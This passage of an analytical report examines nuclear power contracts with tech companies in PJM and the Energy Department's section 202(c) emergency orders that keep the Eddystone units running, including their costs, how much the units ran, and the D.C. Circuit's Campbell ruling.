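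Higher capacity prices have also improved reactors' finances. For a reactor that runs at 90% of full output, the 2024/25 price was worth about $1.30 per megawatt-hour. The 2028/29 price is worth about $15, as much as the largest possible tax credit. While such prices last, it is unlikely that any reactor covered by these contracts is close to shutting down. Talen itself describes its Amazon contract modestly, as a way to reduce its market risk and its reliance on the tax credit. If the government pays less in credits as a result, taxpayers also gain.

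The case for the contracts is stronger after 2032, when the credit ends and capacity prices may have fallen. Owners also have to decide whether to renew their licenses, which can mean spending on equipment that must last another 20 years. Vistra said it would begin planning renewals at all three plants now that it had Meta's commitment.

The license dates suggest that renewal matters more at some reactors than at others. Perry can run until 2046 under its current license, which covers nearly all of a 20-year contract starting in December 2026. Susquehanna's licenses expire in 2042 and 2044, so Talen can complete its Amazon contract without renewing either. Davis-Besse's license expires in 2037, about ten years before a contract starting in December 2027 would end. Beaver Valley Unit 1's license expires in 2036, two years after Vistra expects to complete its uprates. An owner would be unlikely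 to pay for a major uprate with only two years to recover the cost, so the uprate and the renewal at Beaver Valley probably depend on each other.

Of Vistra's plants, Davis-Besse looks the most vulnerable to a future fall in prices. It employs more than 600 people to run a single 908 MW reactor, or about 66 for every 100 MW, compared with about 40 at Beaver Valley. Three Mile Island Unit 1, which was similar in size and also the only working reactor at its site, closed when prices were low. A 20-year contract could help keep Davis-Besse open in the 2030s, though even there high prices might have been enough to justify renewing the license.

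The contracts are more likely to have caused the uprates. Krishnan reports that Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the Google projects. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, two and a half times the cost per kilowatt of restarting Crane. Spread over 20 years of output at 90% of capacity, it is about $31 per megawatt-hour before interest, fuel and other running costs. An owner could lose a lot of money on such a project if prices fell back to their 2024 level, so Constellation plausibly wanted a committed buyer first.

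In October 2026, DOE also offered Vistra a loan of up to $4.2 billion for the 433 MW of uprates and for modernizing the plants, according to Morningstar's *Energy Department Makes $4.2 Billion Conditional Loan Commitment to Vistra* (2026). Vistra must meet DOE's conditions before it receives any money. The offer came nine months after Vistra said Meta had given it the certainty to invest, which raises the same doubt as the Crane loan about whether the project needed public money. DOE says the project will preserve nearly 4,000 MW and add the 433 MW, but the larger figure is the plants' entire capacity, and their licenses all run until at least 2036.

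## Federal emergency orders that keep Eddystone and other fossil plants open

Constellation wanted to close Eddystone Units 3 and 4, its old oil and gas units near Philadelphia, and neither PJM nor the market monitor objected. On May 30, 2025, the day before the planned retirement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company to keep them available. DOE has renewed the order six times, and the current order runs through February 18, 2027.

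### What section 202(c) allows

Wright acted under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote in 1935 with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. The section lets the Energy Secretary order plants to run, and companies to connect equipment or deliver power, during a war or when "an emergency exists". The causes it lists are a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating plants, and "other causes", among others. The Secretary can act without a request from the plant's owner, the state or the grid operator.

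The law does not define an emergency, but DOE's regulations describe one as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which might result from a breakdown, bad weather or a sudden jump in demand. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days, although DOE can renew it. It must also allow the plant to run only during the hours when the emergency requires it.

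Before 2025, DOE mostly used this power during short crises. In December 2022, for example, it let plants in PJM run more than their permits normally allow during Winter Storm Elliott. In May 2025, it began using the power on its own initiative to stop planned retirements, first at the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and a week later at Eddystone. Utility Dive lists later orders for plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

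### The seven Eddystone orders

Eddystone's two 380 MW units date from 1967 to 1970. They boil water to drive steam turbines, which makes them expensive to run and slow to start. Units of this type often take more than 12 hours to start.

Constellation told PJM in December 2023 that it expected the units to be uneconomic. The capacity price rose more than ninefold in the July 2024 auction, ten months before the closing date, but Constellation kept its plan to close them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and four other groups argue in their *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing*, a challenge to the fifth order from June 2026, that the units were therefore not worth keeping even at high prices. That is probably right, but Constellation's decision is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the company's other plants in PJM earn more when capacity is scarce.

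| Order | Issued | In force until | Main grounds, or grounds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-25-4 | May 30, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | Demand growth and plant retirements |
| 202-25-8 | August 28, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | Same as before |
| 202-25-10 | November 25, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | High winter demand |
| 202-26-17 | February 23, 2026 | May 24, 2026 | Winter Storm Fern and a national reliability forecast |
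| 202-26-24 | May 21, 2026 | August 22, 2026 | Two coal plants' decision to stay open |
| 202-26-40 | August 21, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | Heat and high demand in summer 2026 |
| 202-26-52 | November 20, 2026 | February 18, 2027 | Availability when demand is highest |

Constellation must keep the units ready, and PJM must use "economic dispatch", calling on the cheapest available plants first. NRDC objects that this lets Eddystone run whenever its power is cheap enough, even without a shortage, while the law allows it to run only during the hours the emergency requires. The objection seems correct under the law's text, at least if the orders conflict with environmental rules, but it matters less in practice because Eddystone is expensive to run.

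The second order introduced the ban on counting the units as capacity. DOE's only stated reason for the orders is a shortage of generating plants, which seems more like a reason to count the units. DOE may have wanted to keep them from lowering the auction price, since a lower price would discourage investment in new plants. But under the ban, customers pay for Eddystone on top of all the capacity that PJM buys at auction.

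### DOE's case for an emergency

Most of the Department of Energy's (DOE) evidence concerns the years up to 2030, and much of it is about data centers. *Order No. 202-26-40*, the sixth in the series, cites 11.7 GW of data-center requests at the Pennsylvania utility PPL and 40.2 GW under contract at Dominion. It also cites DOE modeling from July 2025, which projects that PJM would run short of power for 430 hours in a year of average weather if demand grew by about 25 GW, including 15 GW from data centers, and owners closed about 17 GW of coal, gas and oil plants.

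NRDC says the model exaggerates demand growth and closures and allows for too few new plants. The projected closures look doubtful at today's prices. The owners of Keystone and Conemaugh, two coal plants in western Pennsylvania, had planned to stop burning coal by the end of 2028. They reconsidered because of the demand expected from data centers, and in April 2026 they reached a settlement with the state that lets them continue. DOE cites this as proof that PJM needs the plants, but it is also evidence that owners will keep some plants open without a federal order.

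DOE also relies on a 2023 report in which PJM warned that 40 GW of plants could retire by 2030. The economist James Wilson criticized PJM for assuming that capacity prices would stay low while reserves shrank. His criticism seemed right when the 2026/27 auction produced a reserve margin of about 19%, compared with the 15% PJM had forecast. The margin fell to about 15% in the 2027/28 auction, a year later than forecast.

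DOE is therefore right that PJM is heading for a shortage, but it is much less clear that PJM had an emergency in 2025 or 2026. All seven orders fall within delivery years for which PJM bought enough capacity without Eddystone. The first delivery year with a shortfall begins in June 2027.

DOE responds that a plant is hard to bring back once its staff have left, its permits have lapsed and its owner has started to dismantle it. The $1.6 billion cost of restarting Crane suggests that this is a good practical argument. PJM also supported the first order because it was worried about retirements and rising demand, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Online in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). But the law requires an emergency, and DOE's argument could justify keeping almost any old plant open in a region where demand is expected to grow.

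DOE's evidence about weather is closer to what the law describes. DOE cites PJM's alerts on 20 days in the summer of 2025 and Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. NRDC replies that most of these alerts are precautions. During the storm, PJM declared the lowest of three national alert levels, at which a grid operator is using all its available plants but still meeting demand. In its earlier emergency orders, DOE had waited for the next level. Demand during the storm peaked at 140,049 MW, below the 145,700 MW that PJM had expected for the winter. DOE used the storm in its fifth order to justify keeping the units open through the summer.

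DOE had better evidence for its orders in the summer of 2026. Demand reached 162.7 GW on July 2, above PJM's forecast summer peak of 156.4 GW. In May, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, had judged that PJM was not at elevated risk that summer, even without the plants DOE was holding open. PJM met demand, but with a smaller margin than it had expected.

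### How much the units have run

The units generated 26,971 MWh from June to December 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-17*. That was roughly 0.7% of the about 3.9 million MWh they would have generated at full output.

A plant that sits idle nearly all year can still be worth keeping if it prevents blackouts during a cold snap. PJM estimated that winter would account for 88% of the electricity it might fail to deliver in 2025/26.

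Winter Storm Fern has been the best test of the orders so far. The two units ran for more than 124 combined hours from January 26 to 29, according to a DOE figure quoted by the American Public Power Association. The maximum possible was 192 hours. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, later told Congress that grid operators credited plants under DOE orders with "material contributions" during the storm.

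PJM's daily reports, which NRDC reviewed, show a less impressive performance. On January 28 and 29 the units ran at their minimum output, even when demand peaked at about 8 a.m. on January 29. They stopped at noon that day and did not run again, although the cold lasted until February 2 and PJM kept using other plants under a separate emergency order. NRDC suspects a problem with fuel, equipment or transmission. Unit 4 had already gone offline on June 23, 2025, during a heat wave, and a leaking tube kept it from starting on July 28.

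PJM may have run Eddystone at minimum output to hold it in reserve, since a steam unit that is already running can raise its output much faster than a cold one can start. PJM has not explained why it ran the units, so it is hard to say whether they mattered. It never declared the kind of capacity emergency in which it penalizes plants that fail to deliver. Wright has said that keeping plants open has likely saved hundreds of American lives, but DOE's announcement gave no calculation, and nothing in Eddystone's record supports a claim of that size.

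### Who pays, and how much

DOE's orders come with no federal money, according to NRDC's *Groups Challenge the Trump Administration's Illegal Eddystone Plant Extension*. Constellation and PJM agreed on payments based on PJM's existing formula for must-run plants. FERC approved a plan to spread the cost across all of PJM, in proportion to each retail supplier's share of the region's capacity requirement, so a household in Chicago helps pay for a plant near Philadelphia. Sharing the cost this way fits DOE's claim that the shortage is regional. NRDC says customers have no clear way to get their money back if a court finds the orders unlawful.

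Customers paid $281,858 for most of the first order and more than $8.6 million in total from June 2025 through February 2026. The total averages about $31,500 a day, close to the Sierra Club's estimate of $34,336. Another estimate, $17.4 million per quarter, now looks far too high.

These charges are small by PJM's standards. Spread over the units' 760 MW, they come to about $41 per megawatt-day, compared with an auction price of $269.92 for the same year. The auction price applies to accredited capacity, but even if PJM accredited only half of the units' capacity, the charges would come to about $83 per megawatt-day. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the orders so far, but it could become a stronger one if DOE keeps renewing them, because boilers more than 50 years old are likely to need major repairs.

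The pollution is harder to measure because DOE's orders don't include emissions, even though their output figures come from a federal emissions database, and PJM's daily reports don't list which fuel the units burned. Old steam units typically emit 0.6 to 0.9 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so these would have emitted roughly 16,000 to 24,000 tons from June to December 2025. The net increase is smaller, since other plants would have supplied some of that power. Local pollution, which is worse when the units burn oil, matters more to people in nearby Chester, who already live among heavy industry and waste sites.

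### Short orders for extreme weather

PJM has also asked DOE for emergency orders of the older kind. On January 24, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern arrived, it requested permission for every plant in the region to run at full output regardless of pollution limits. DOE agreed the next day and later extended the order through February 2. PJM made similar requests during hot weather in May, June and July. DOE lists seven resulting orders, but one is the fifth Eddystone order, which leaves six.

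These orders covered particular days and ended when the weather improved. NRDC argues that they give DOE a cheaper and more precise way to deal with real emergencies. This is true as long as PJM has enough plants to call on. The best reason for DOE to want longer orders is that it can't use a weather order to run a plant that closed the year before, but this reason is weaker because it isn't clear that Eddystone was needed in January.

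### The Campbell ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected DOE's approach on September 11, 2026, in a case about Campbell, a Michigan coal plant. A week before its Eddystone order, DOE had ordered Campbell to stay open. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning to replace it, and both Michigan's utility regulator and the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan.

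In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Pillard wrote for a three-judge panel that DOE may use section 202(c) only when it identifies a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that risk calls for immediate action by DOE rather than the states. The panel read "emergency" in its ordinary sense, as something that demands action now, and also considered the neighboring provisions. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets federal regulators compel a connection or sale when a state or utility asks. The judges took section 202(c)'s placement after both as a sign that Congress meant it as a last resort.

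The panel also gave weight to the fact that states have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century, while the federal government regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. If DOE could call any long-term risk an emergency, it could make those decisions for the states. The court said that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

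The court canceled the order because DOE's evidence failed this test. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, DOE had shown "the mere possibility" of a shortfall without specifying how severe it might be, when and where it might happen, or how likely it was.

On October 26 DOE asked the panel or the full court to reconsider, arguing that the law does not require the department to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states backed the request, saying the panel had limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

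### What the ruling means for Eddystone

The court canceled only an order for Campbell, so the Eddystone orders remain in force. But environmental groups and state bodies challenged the first Eddystone order in the same court in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups, States Challenge DOE Power Plant Retirement Delay* (2025) reports. The judges who hear those challenges will have to follow the Campbell ruling unless the full court changes it.

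The first Eddystone order looks vulnerable in court. When DOE issued it, PJM had just bought enough capacity for the coming year, and DOE relied mainly on warnings about the rest of the decade. PJM's later auction shortfalls are unlikely to help DOE defend it, because courts generally judge an order by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

DOE has a better chance of defending the later orders because it can now cite the size and date of a shortfall, which were missing in the Campbell case. Michigan's regulator had also approved both Campbell's closure and its replacement, whereas in Pennsylvania the closure of Eddystone was Constellation's business decision. PJM reviewed that decision and, according to NRDC, found that the grid would stay reliable and the region would have enough capacity without the units. But PJM made that finding before its auctions began to fall short. The D.C. Circuit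 left open the possibility of DOE acting when states, utilities and grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond", and PJM's support for the first order helps DOE argue that they were.

NRDC could answer that PJM and the states are already responding, such as through the planned backstop purchase. It also argues that Eddystone will be less useful once its capacity interconnection rights move to Crane, because the grid may not be able to carry Eddystone's power when lines are full. The current order ends more than three months before the first delivery year with a shortfall. But it covers most of the winter, when PJM's risk is highest, so DOE's best defense of the order would be a specific forecast of winter supply problems.

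DOE's public explanation is more general. In *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026), which DOE issued ten weeks after the ruling, Wright said that the most valuable power plants are those that perform when people need them most. DOE did not address the court's decision there. It had already changed its legal wording in August, between the court hearing and the ruling. The first order cited "resource adequacy concerns", a phrase that does not appear in section 202(c), while the sixth cited "a sudden increase in demand", which closely follows the law's wording.

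The renewals also make the orders hard to challenge before they expire. Opponents must ask DOE to reconsider an order before they can go to court. DOE issued its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) for the first order on January 10, 2026, more than four months after that order had expired. It responded on the second order in March, also months after that order had expired.

If the Campbell ruling stands, DOE could still use Eddystone in a real emergency, but someone would have to keep the units staffed and repaired between emergencies. PJM's must-run contracts are meant for transmission problems, so keeping an unprofitable plant open for a regional shortage would probably require a new kind of contract, FERC's approval, and an agreed way to share the cost.
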